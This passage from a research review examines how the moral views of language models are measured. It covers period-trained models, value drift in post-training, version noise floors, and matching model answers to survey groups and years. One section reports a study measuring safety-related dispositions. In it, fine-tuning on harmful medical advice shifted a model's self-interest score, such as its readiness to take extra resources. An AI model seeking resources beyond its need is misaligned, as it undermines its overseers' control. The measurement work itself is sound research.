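Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie with GPT-5.5 in *Time Machine Experiments*, the most direct test so far of a period-limited model's moral views. They started with about 420 question wordings, including Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), choosing the question in each subject on which Americans' answers had changed most.

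They then removed questions that a model from 1930 couldn't answer, that a reader today wouldn't understand, or that asked for something other than a moral judgement. For example, they rejected a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer because it asks for a fact. Of the 41 questions left, they chose eight from Gallup and four from the GSS. The subjects were:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
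- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations, interracial marriage and the employment of an openly gay teacher
- the death penalty, physical punishment of children and police permits for buying guns

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". They left out the word "wrong", which was in the original 1969 question, so that the judgement would come from the model. Some sentences took several attempts. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy" as though it meant giving birth, so the researchers added the word "deliberately".

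Each model answered every question 25 times, and the comparison used, where possible, an answer that reflected its most common verdict. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie, for instance, called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" and hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable".

The ten disagreements don't show that the two models would disagree on most moral questions. Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, and they chose the GSS questions because opinion on them had changed. Much of the disagreement comes from this selection. A list that included theft, cruelty and broken promises would probably have produced much more agreement.

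The method may also have exaggerated the contrast. In 94 of 300 initial attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to two kinds of verdict. Khan and colleagues found that forced choices like this can create apparent preferences. Using the most common verdict also hides division within a model's answers, such as Talkie's split answers on euthanasia and physical punishment.

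### Comparing Talkie with the oldest polls

Yakura and colleagues also checked whether Talkie took the same side as the public in the oldest available poll. It did on five of the eight Gallup questions. They suggest leaving out the abortion question because the 1962 poll asked about one particular case, which makes the result five out of seven.

This is very weak evidence that Talkie's answers reflect its period. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls 36 percent of the time, and at least five of seven 23 percent of the time. Yakura and colleagues don't report how many polls GPT-5.5 matched, so we can't tell whether Talkie matched them any better. The two models disagreed on ten of the twelve questions, so GPT-5.5 could have matched anywhere from one to five of the same eight polls, depending on which two questions they agreed on.

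Checking whether a model takes the majority's side also can't identify the year its views reflect. If most people disapproved of something from 1936 to 1969, a model that disapproves will match the majority in every poll from those years.

The bigger obstacle is that opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, after Talkie's cutoff. The Gallup questions date from 5 to 39 years after the cutoff, and the GSS began in 1972. If the public changed its mind in the meantime, a model that perfectly reflected the opinions of 1930 would fail to match the polls. Yakura and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't test Talkie against opinion from its own period. The gap between cutoff and polling is even longer for TypewriterLM and GPT-1900.

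### What a comparison across periods requires

Yakura and colleagues mainly wanted to see how talking to Talkie affects people. They assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and try to predict its moral judgements. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people of different periods valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

The average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among participants assigned to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. The experiment shows that Talkie changed participants' view of the past, but not that their new view was more accurate.

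Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments of this kind. They apply equally when researchers use a period-limited model to check surveys.

| Requirement | What researchers need to establish | Difficulty in the Talkie study |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts the model learned from, and whose views they represent | The texts are surviving print, and the polls used as an outside check are later |
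| Temporal integrity | That no later information enters through training, post-training, prompts or other software | Talkie has known leaks, and Claude helped to train its conversational version |
| Interaction specification | That the choice of questions, prompts and answers didn't create the result | The questions were contested, and the researchers selected one answer from many |
| Comparative attribution | Which differences between the two models, other than their cutoffs, could explain the result | GPT-5.5 also differs in size, ability, style and post-training |

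Yakura and colleagues are inconsistent about which version of Talkie they used. They refer to the post-trained version in one appendix, but say in another that the model had no training in following instructions. The difference matters because Claude's feedback could have introduced present-day moral views into the post-trained version, but not into the base model.

A better comparison is the modern counterpart to Talkie that Levine and colleagues trained on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Comparing the base versions of the two models would remove the differences in size and post-training. It wouldn't fully isolate the effect of the text's date, because web pages and 1920s newspapers also differ in who wrote them and why.

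### Published text and public opinion

Even a model with no leaks learns from what people published, which may differ from what the public thought. The psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2024 that models trained on historical text could stand in for past populations in psychological research. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes their term for these simulated people, "faux individuals".

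In the Scientific American interview *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum infers that a model trained on the writing of another culture or period would pick up some of its mentality. He bases this on two findings. ChatGPT's simulated answers to 70 survey experiments correlated at about 0.9 with the results from real people, and current models resemble Western populations, whose writing dominates their training text.

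Both arguments depend on modern evidence. Unlike historical text, today's training text includes posts and comments by very large numbers of ordinary people. And even a high correlation is weak evidence that a model gets the level of opinion right.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues, by contrast, that these models represent surviving archives, not past minds or populations, and that those archives were shaped by who could write, what kinds of text they wrote and what libraries preserved. It separates claims about texts, claims about public discussion and claims about populations, which each need different support.

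*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave one of them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is good evidence that such stereotypes appeared in print, but it doesn't show what share of Poles believed them. Because the prompt named the subject, the output also doesn't show how often newspapers raised it.

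The gap between print and the public could easily produce an error of decades. Suppose that 50 percent of an educated tenth of the population approve of something, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Public approval is then 23 percent. But if the educated tenth write 80 percent of the published text, and both groups write what they think, approval in print is 44 percent:

public: 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 percent

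print: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 percent

Suppose 44 percent of the opinions printed in 1930 approved of a practice, but only 23 percent of the public did. If public approval then rises by half a point a year, it will take 42 years to reach 44 percent, so a model that perfectly reproduced the printed opinions of 1930 would best fit a poll from 1972. The error can also go the other way, since people may tolerate in private what they would condemn in print.

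Varnum acknowledges that surviving texts over-represent educated elites. He suggests adjusting the models' answers using present-day psychological research on social class, and checking them against other historical records. The adjustment assumes that class affected opinion in the past as it does now. Neither method can recover the views of people who left no record. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, also raises the concern that a model may blur the differences between the people who did write.

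### Tracking attitudes through each decade's books

Before large period-limited models existed, researchers used old text to study how attitudes changed. One method is to train word embeddings separately on the text of each decade. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Researchers can then measure, for example, whether the numbers for "doctor" and "woman" become more similar over time. This measures association rather than moral judgement. "Abortion" might be close to "crime" because writers condemned it or because newspapers reported trials.

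In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019, a set they call BookPAGE. They gave three existing language models further training on the novels of each decade, then asked the models to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is...". The share of completions that described a woman was 8 percent for the 1950s and 22 percent for the 2010s.

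The trend is plausible, but the counts are small. The researchers collected 50 completions per prompt, so the increase is from four women to eleven. They also highlight a rise from 4 to 12 percent in the 1990s, but that is from two women to six and could easily be due to chance.

These models learned from modern text before they were trained on the novels, so they are not period-limited. Their earlier training data probably included many of the novels too, since between 59 and 92 percent of each decade's titles appear in Books3, a collection that developers have used to train language models. The novelists were also mostly white, male, heterosexual and Christian. Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the differences between decades come mainly from the novels rather than the original models. Even so, a change in who appears as a chief executive in fiction might reflect changes in the workforce,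 in authors' attitudes or in what sells.

### Models with later cutoffs

Models with cutoffs after polling began would provide a better check on the survey method. The latest cutoff among the Ranke-4B models is 1946, about ten years after Gallup's first questions. Göttlich and colleagues hope such models will extend measures of attitudes further back in time. They say their models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their periods more reliably than prompted modern models do, but their article gives no figures.

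Luo and colleagues also mention several families of models with a separate cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024. Their developers built them for financial forecasting, and the largest has 4 billion parameters. The GSS and the World Values Survey both ran during those years, so researchers could ask each model the surveys' moral questions and find the survey year its answers match most closely.

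If the method works, models with later training cutoffs should most closely match later surveys. The survey year need not equal the cutoff. If published opinion were always 20 years ahead of the public, the models' answers would be too, but each later model would still match a later survey, as long as later surveys existed. Yakura and colleagues recommend a similar series of models, because comparing models that differ only in their cutoffs separates the effect of the date from that of size or style. The test would need questions on which opinion changed a lot within those years, since a small shift could be hidden by the errors of such small models.

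## Changes between training stages and model versions

Successive commercial models differ in more than their training cutoffs, because a company may also change the training text, the post-training, the model's size and its guidelines on how the model should behave. A new version may be more accepting of abortion than the last one because the public has become more accepting, or because the company trained the model on different example answers.

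### Learning from example answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and continues with preference training on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models at regular intervals during both stages to see when their views changed.

The study started with base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The 550 test questions covered 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and family values, and came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. Each model answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. A model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions.

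Two measures describe how a stance changes during a stage of training:

drift magnitude = probability of the stance at the end − probability at the start

drift time = training steps taken to reach the stance's highest or lowest level / total steps

A stance counts as having reached that level once it is within the level's 95 percent confidence interval. For instance, training Llama 3 3B on the WildChat dataset raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, so almost all of the change came in the first tenth of training.

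WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains answers written by text-davinci-003, one of the models in the OpinionQA study. Training the same Llama model on Alpaca raised neutral answers about immigration by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. The difference reflects the training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

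People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but the examples also taught moral views unintentionally. Most of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals by GPT-3.5, so Llama 3 learned an older model's tendency to avoid taking sides. This makes it harder to date a model's moral views by its training cutoff, because a model can be trained on both recent text and example answers from an earlier model.

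### Learning from preferences

Bhatia and colleagues then tried three methods of preference training:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second model to score answers, then trains the main model to get high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) uses the pairs directly, with no second model.
- **SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) also uses the pairs directly, but ignores the starting point and aims to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

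The formula for DPO shows why preference training might leave moral views alone. Let A be the preferred answer and B the rejected one, p the probability that the model gives an answer now, and p₀ the probability before this stage. Training tries to minimise

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss falls when A gains probability relative to B. If A and B take the same side on abortion and differ only in length or tone, the model can reduce the loss without changing its stance.

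Most pairs in the two widely used datasets that Bhatia and colleagues tested looked like this. The table shows how training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, changed the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training on such data as minimal or absent. The abortion figures are fairly small, but two of the climate figures are larger than the 0.15 shift in support for immigration that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced. Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect with WildChat, but may not with other datasets.

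To test what preference training can do when the answers clearly disagree, the researchers had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained one copy of each model to prefer the supporting answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. These are the results for abortion, starting from models already trained on WildChat.

| Model and method | Change in support when supporting answers were preferred | Change in opposition when opposing answers were preferred |
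|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3 3B, DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Llama 3 3B, SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B, PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, DPO | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Qwen 3 4B, SimPO | +0.28 | −0.01 |

DPO moved the same model strongly towards supporting or opposing abortion, depending only on which answers were labelled "better". The training text, its cutoff and the answers were identical. A model's position on a moral shift can therefore depend on a choice made late in training that cannot be inferred from its cutoff.

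The comparison between DPO, PPO and SimPO is less reliable. Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two, so each step could change the model much more, which may explain some of DPO's apparent strength. PPO also moved abortion answers by about 0.35 in the printed results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Those results list identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be a mistake, but they are still a reason to doubt that PPO always preserves a model's earlier views.

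The family-values results show a problem with the scoring. Training Llama with DPO to prefer traditional views of the family raised its probability of opposing "family and relationship values" by 0.20, but also raised its probability of supporting them by 0.18. GPT-4o was given only that topic name when it classified the answers, so it could have counted a defence of traditional marriage as support, although the study's own scheme counts it as opposition. The abortion results avoid this problem because supporting abortion has a clearer meaning.

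*Value Drifts* shows that post-training can change a model's moral answers a great deal, but it does not measure whether those answers move closer to the ones people gave in a particular country or survey year. The models it tests are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### How much successive versions differ

Changes between released versions can be large even when the developer does not set out to change the model's views. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer. It used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three versions of the prompt.

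Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points expected by chance. The score fell in 47.5 percent of cases. For example, three successive Qwen models of the same size scored 41, 65 and 43 percent on a test of social stereotypes.

Unlike a moral survey, these benchmarks have correct answers, and four of the five were modified for the study. Still, the results give a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour changes in an ordinary update. Public opinion changes much more slowly. If approval of a practice rises by half a percentage point a year, two versions released six months apart should differ by only a quarter of a point. An eight-point change would take 16 years at that rate. If moral answers vary as much between versions as these scores do, changes in public opinion can't explain most of the difference.

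*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) tested moral judgements directly by giving 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a student copying answers in an exam. Most of the descriptions involved one of six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

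On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest gap was on loyalty. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and most of OpenAI's formed a distinct group. For almost every company, the ratings of larger and more capable models differed more from Americans' ratings than those of smaller and earlier models did.

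The American ratings come from a study published in 2015, so this apparent trend away from the public may only be a trend away from the views it held then. Suppose Americans gave disloyalty an average rating of 2.5 then and 2.1 now. A series of models with ratings of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1 would move away from the 2015 figure but end at the current one. Another series could fall below both figures. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, so the results don't show whether the newer models are ahead of the public or have kept up with it.

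Newer models also tend to be more capable, so the study can't separate the effect of date from that of capability. Tao and colleagues found no trend on the traditional-secular axis across five OpenAI versions.

Models from the same company resemble each other, which suggests that something specific to the company matters. Post-training is a plausible explanation, since companies draw on much of the same public text but collect their own example answers and preferences. Kirgis says this fits the results, but that the study can't establish where in training the differences arise. One suggestion is that companies deliberately encourage honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty. A model would then give a lenient rating to a story about an employee who speaks frankly about their employer's failings, for reasons unrelated to changing public attitudes to loyalty.

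### How often an unchanged model disagrees with itself

Before attributing a difference to a new version, researchers need to know how much the old version's answers vary on their own. This variation is the noise floor. If a model answers "yes" with probability p each time, two separate answers will disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 92 percent of the time, two independently sampled answers will differ about 15 percent of the time, even though the model has not changed. If it answers "yes" 60 percent of the time, they will differ 48 percent of the time.

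Huang measured this with moral dilemmas by sending three models exactly the same prompts days or weeks apart, with their reasoning turned off.

| Model | Time between tests | Same answer both times | Change in average stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

GPT-5.6-Luna changed about one answer in seven, but its average stance barely moved because changes in opposite directions cancelled out over thousands of answers. Counting changed answers would exaggerate how much the model's views had shifted. A comparison between versions should use averages taken over enough answers.

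The number needed is easy to underestimate. For a question asked n times of each version, the average difference that chance alone produces is about

1.13 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 600 answers per score and an average score of 57 percent, two runs of the same model would differ by an average of 2.3 points by chance, close to the 2.2 that Fan and colleagues obtained by simulation. If a study instead asks each version one yes-or-no question 25 times, and the model is evenly divided, the average difference rises to 11 points. A study that small could easily report a generation's worth of moral change when the model had not changed.

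*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied this kind of check systematically. It tested safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model declines extra resources it doesn't need, in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question came in six wordings. Kaplan put every question to every version of the models twice and compared the two sets of answers. On questions about self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance would produce.

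Kaplan also calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80 percent of the time. This is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance if the test were repeated. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points when a model nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6 to 11 points when its answers were more mixed. Since moral shifts happen on questions that divide people, 6 to 11 points is probably the better guide for moral surveys, at least for models whose answers are mixed.

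If public opinion moves half a point a year, 3 points represent six years of change and 11 points represent 22. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions, so a test that detects 3 points with 30 questions would need about 4,300 to detect the quarter-point change expected over six months. Researchers therefore have little chance of showing that a model's moral views have shifted with the public's from one version to the next. They would do better to compare versions several years apart.

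Using a better AI system to score the answers would not help much, because scoring errors accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variation in Kaplan's comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness. An average over many subjects can also hide a real change. In a preliminary run, training on harmful medical advice lowered the self-interest score by 18 points, while the average over seven kinds of behaviour showed no clear change.

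Kaplan notes that earlier studies of changes between versions, including Naser's (2026) study of moral values across released versions of 14 models, don't state how small a change they could detect. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a small reported change is real, or how large a change a study that found "no difference" might have missed.

### Changes under the same model name

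A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, because a company can update the system behind it. Huang repeated some tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks, using the same model identifier, and found that its preference had shifted away from the option printed first by about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimate comes from only 11 matched groups, and it concerns a preference for a position on the page, not a moral view. But in a survey that always lists the permissive option first, this change would look like a move towards stricter views.

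Studies have also found larger changes in models that kept the same name. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. An earlier comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. They also measured how often a single version disagreed with itself. The rate was 2.8 percent in one case and 7.0 percent in the other, well below the rate for GPT-5.6-Luna.

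An apparent change between model versions may come from a difference in how researchers accessed the model. Kaplan's results for an unmodified model varied by up to 3 points depending on the server it ran on. Software between the user and the model can also add text to requests. Huang found that, even at minimum settings, Anthropic's command-line program adds about 500 characters to each request, and OpenAI's adds descriptions of four tools. A researcher who tests one version through such a program and the next through a direct connection changes both the model and the text it receives.

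Reasoning settings can matter far more. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The two copies' self-interest scores differed by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and by 30 points with reasoning off. If two versions of a commercial model reason for different lengths of time by default, a survey could find a change that comes from the extra reasoning, or miss one that the reasoning hides. Testing both versions with reasoning on and off, where the company allows it, would help distinguish these cases.

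### Written guidelines

Companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In these documents, both companies ask their models to treat contested political and moral questions even-handedly, but not to treat every question as open. The companies revise these documents, and whether a question is treated as contested or settled can affect a model's answer.

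Guidelines influence a model through the same training stages that Bhatia and colleagues studied. A company can write example answers that follow the guidelines, or use the guidelines to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic used written principles to judge answers when it trained the model in the GlobalOpinionQA study. WildChat's effect on Llama shows how quickly a model can learn to give neutral answers. If a company trained a model to stop taking sides on abortion, the model's answers could change within a small fraction of one training stage, with no change in public opinion or in the original training text.

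Researchers using surveys could easily misread such a change. Suppose public approval of a practice was 50 percent in 2000, 60 percent in 2010 and 70 percent in 2020. One version of a model gives 72 percent, which is closest to the 2020 survey. The company then adds the subject to its list of contested questions, and the next version gives 50 percent for each side, which matches the 2000 survey. The model appears to have moved back 20 years, although the only change is that it no longer takes a side. If the company instead declared the question settled, the next version might answer "yes" almost every time and appear to be ahead of the public.

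Guidelines can also follow public opinion. As a society comes to agree on a question, a company may stop treating it as contested, and the model's answers will then move in the same direction as the public's. The answers would probably change all at once, when a new version comes out, rather than gradually as opinion does. A model used in many countries would also give the new answers in places where people still disagree.

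If a model's answers change between versions, a few checks could suggest that new guidelines are the cause. Neutral answers and refusals should change sharply on the subjects the guidelines cover and much less on others. The model's estimates of public opinion should stay about the same, because a rule about taking sides doesn't change the model's information about what Americans believed in 2020. Researchers could ask both versions each question twice, once for the model's own view and once for its estimate of a population's view. If only the own-view answers changed, new pretraining text would be a less likely explanation. This test can't separate guidelines from other changes in post-training, though, because new example answers could also change the model's stated views without affecting its estimates.

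### Separating the causes

Each possible cause calls for a different comparison.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Newer training text | Base models that differ only in their training cutoffs |
| Different example answers | Copies of one base model, fine-tuned on different examples |
| Different preferences | Copies of one fine-tuned model, trained on the same pairs of answers with different labels |
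| New guidelines | Copies of one model, post-trained under the old and new documents |
| Greater size or capability | Models of different sizes with the same text and post-training |
| More reasoning, or text added to the prompt | One version with each setting changed separately |
| An unannounced update | The same prompts at regular intervals, alongside an open model whose files stay the same |
| Chance | One version tested twice under identical conditions |

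Outside researchers can make the last three comparisons, at least in part, on commercial models. The others require either access to the training process or open models that researchers can train themselves. Bhatia and colleagues made the second and third comparisons, and their results show that either example answers or preferences can be enough to change a model's moral stance.

The effect of the training cutoff is much less certain, because researchers would need to vary it separately from post-training. The simplest design uses two base models, one trained on older text and one on newer text, and post-trains one copy of each on older data and another copy on newer data. The invented figures below show what share of each copy's answers might be permissive.

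| | Older post-training data | Newer post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Older training text | 50% | 60% |
| Newer training text | 53% | 63% |

Here the newer text adds 3 points and the newer post-training adds 10. A company would normally release only the models in the top left and bottom right corners. The public would see a 13-point rise but couldn't tell from those two results that most of it came from post-training. In practice the two effects might not simply add up, which is another reason to test all four combinations.

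Liu and colleagues suggested that recent annotators and recent text might both explain why models match the latest survey wave, and this design could test each explanation. The small models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024 could serve as the base models. The post-training data would also need careful dating. WildChat's examples come from conversations with GPT-3.5, so the views in them may be older than the dataset's date suggests.

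Testing whether new model versions follow changes in public opinion requires several questions on which opinion has changed by different amounts, including some on which it has not changed or has reversed. For each question, researchers would subtract the old version's answer from the new one's, then do the same for surveys taken around the dates of the two versions. If models follow the public, the two sets of changes should be correlated across questions. A model that becomes more permissive with each release would move in the same direction on every question, even where public opinion had reversed.

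Few surveys are available for such a test yet, because nearly all the commercial models researchers have compared came out after 2020. The General Social Survey and Gallup's polls cover the years since, but only for the United States, so a comparison across many countries will have to wait for the World Values Survey's eighth wave.

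## Telling a model's era from its population

Most studies of models' moral views vary either the population or the date. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with 60 groups of Americans but treated four years of polls as one date. Liu and colleagues compared models with three survey waves but treated each country as one public. Yakura and colleagues tested a model with a known training cutoff, but its training text came from the minority of people who published. In each case, a model that seems to match one group in one year may match another group in another year equally well. US opinion on same-sex relations is a good test of how serious this problem is, because it differs greatly across both years and groups.

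### One answer, several matches

Gallup has asked Americans since 2001 whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. Suppose a model's stated distribution puts 68 percent on "morally acceptable". According to Gallup (2026), 67 percent of Americans gave that answer in 2018 and 69 percent in 2021. In May 2026, 62 percent of Americans gave it, but among college graduates the share was 68 percent. The model's answer could therefore resemble that of the US public a few years ago or of college graduates today. Other answers are ambiguous in the same way.

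| Model's answer | Years when the public was within a point of it | Groups that gave it in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | None | Republicans |
| 48% | 2007, 2008, 2009 | People aged 55 and over |
| 55% | 2011, 2012 | People with no education beyond high school |
| 64% | 2015, 2017, 2019, 2023, 2024, 2025 | People aged 35 to 54, people with some college education |
| 68% | 2018, 2021 | College graduates |
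| 81% | None | People aged 18 to 34, Democrats |

These matches are approximate. Gallup asked about 750 people, so the margin of error is 5 points for the public and larger for each group. In Gallup (2025), 57 percent of people aged 55 and over called such relations acceptable, compared with 48 percent a year later. The 2025 figure would match them to the public of 2011 to 2014 instead of 2008.

The General Social Survey (GSS) shows the same overlap with groups from earlier years. Respondents say whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality* (Smith, 2011) reports that 50 percent of people under 30 chose "not wrong at all" in 2010, compared with 41 percent of the public. The unweighted counts on the GSS's *homosex* page imply that the public reached 50 percent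 in 2016. A model that put 50 percent on that option would match both the American public in 2016 and Americans under 30 in 2010.

Education has a similar effect. In 2014, 70 percent of college graduates chose one of the two most lenient options, according to Contexts' *Who thinks sex with same-sex partners is “wrong”?*. The public as a whole reached 69 percent in 2021. Young graduates were probably even further ahead.

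In 2010, only 18 percent of people aged 70 and over chose "not wrong at all", roughly the same as the figure for the whole public in 1992. The age groups in that survey therefore gave answers like those of the whole public at dates about 24 years apart.

Using all four answer options helps only a little. If we exclude "don't know" answers, 52 percent of the young people of 2010 said "not wrong at all", the same as the public of 2016. But only 27 percent of the young people said "always wrong", compared with 39 percent of the public, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.07. The public of 2022 is closer to the young people of 2010, at 0.04. The best match has moved by six years, and the remaining distance is still smaller than the shifts Khan and colleagues produced by changing a question's format.

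### Searching over groups and years

To locate a model properly, researchers would compare its answers with every group g in every survey year t and find the pair with the smallest distance:

best match = the pair (g, t) that minimises W(model's distribution, distribution of group g in year t)

The search has no single answer when groups follow the same curve some years apart. Let F(t) be the share of the public that accepts something in year t, and let L be the number of years by which group g is ahead of the public. Then:

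share of group g in year t = F(t + L)

While opinion is moving steadily in one direction, the model's answer determines only t + L, the sum of the year and the group's lead over the public in years. In the GSS example the sum is 2016, which could mean the public in 2016 (L = 0) or people under 30 in 2010 (L = 6). Every other group adds another possible pair. Asking more questions doesn't help if each group's lead is the same on all of them, because each question then gives the same sum.

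Acceptance of same-sex relations has often risen in parallel across groups. *Older Americans' Moral Attitudes Changing* (Wilke and Saad, 2013) reports that it rose 22 points among people aged 18 to 34 between 2001 and 2013, and 25 points among those 55 and over. In the General Social Survey, the gaps between education levels were as large in 2014 as in the 1970s. According to Gallup, a majority of Democrats have accepted same-sex relations since 2006, while acceptance among the public as a whole first passed 50 percent in 2010.

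### Age, birth year and survey year

Public opinion researchers have a related problem. In *Changing Hearts and Minds*, Downey distinguishes three kinds of effect. An age effect comes from reaching a stage of life, a cohort effect from being born at a particular time, and a period effect from something that happens to most people at once. Separating all three is hard because a person's birth year is the survey year minus their age.

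Downey has built a statistical model of GSS answers that leaves out a separate term for age. Apart from some random variation between surveys, it has the form

log-odds of an answer = a + f(birth year) + g(survey year)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of giving the answer divided by the probability of not giving it. Many combinations of birth year and survey year give the same total, so an answer alone can't identify either of them. Downey also says that the model doesn't uniquely separate the effects of age, period and cohort.

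Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* applied this approach to 53 GSS questions. Between 1972 and 2024, the average share of conservative answers fell by 16.4 percentage points. About 11.8 points of this came from younger generations replacing older ones, and 4.6 from people changing their minds. On average, people became slightly more liberal as they got older.

The young people of one year resemble the public of a later year partly because older generations die and younger people mostly keep their views. People who were young in 2010, for example, make up a growing share of adults. Describing a model's views as those of young people in 2010 or as those of the public in a later year therefore refers partly to the same people. On same-sex relations, people also changed their minds. Downey found that acceptance grew within each generation as well as from one generation to the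 next.

### Questions that can separate a group from a year

To tell a model's era from its population, researchers need questions on which opinion varies differently across groups than across years. If groups disagree but opinion has barely changed over time, the model's answer can identify the group. If groups agree but opinion has changed, the answer can identify the year. Gallup's list of moral issues includes both kinds of question. The 2026 figures come mainly from Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

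| Behaviour | Share calling it acceptable | Gap between the parties in 2026 | What it helps identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% in 2001, 62% in 2026 | 46 points, Democrats more accepting | Group and year together |
| Wearing animal fur | About 60% in 2001, 57% in 2026 | 23 points, Republicans more accepting | Party |
| Medical testing on animals | Mid-60s in 2001, about half in 2026 | 8 points, Republicans more accepting | Year |
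| Extramarital affairs | Under 10% in 2001, still very low | Very small | Neither |

A model that accepts same-sex relations more than the public does might resemble Democrats, or it might resemble the public in another year when acceptance was higher. If it resembles Democrats, it should also accept fur much less than the public has in any year.

A question that can distinguish a year's views from one group's may not work for another group. The question about medical testing on animals can distinguish a year from a party, but not from an age group. Wilke and Saad found no age gap in 2001, but by 2013 acceptance among people aged 18 to 34 had fallen 18 points, to somewhere in the high 40s. That is close to the public's answer in 2026, so a model that gives a similar answer could reflect either young adults in 2013 or the public in 2026.

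Views on gun control offer a different way to distinguish young people from a later public. Downey (2018) found that support for requiring gun permits rose in all groups during the 1980s and 1990s and fell in all of them after 2000. It also found some evidence that people born in the 1980s and 1990s were less supportive than earlier generations. Young people are therefore ahead of the decline, but it is so slow that even a small gap corresponds to many years. The public's support fell from 74 percent in 2010 to 70 percent in 2024. If young people in 2010 were 3 points below the public, they would be about ten years ahead on guns, compared with six on same-sex relations.

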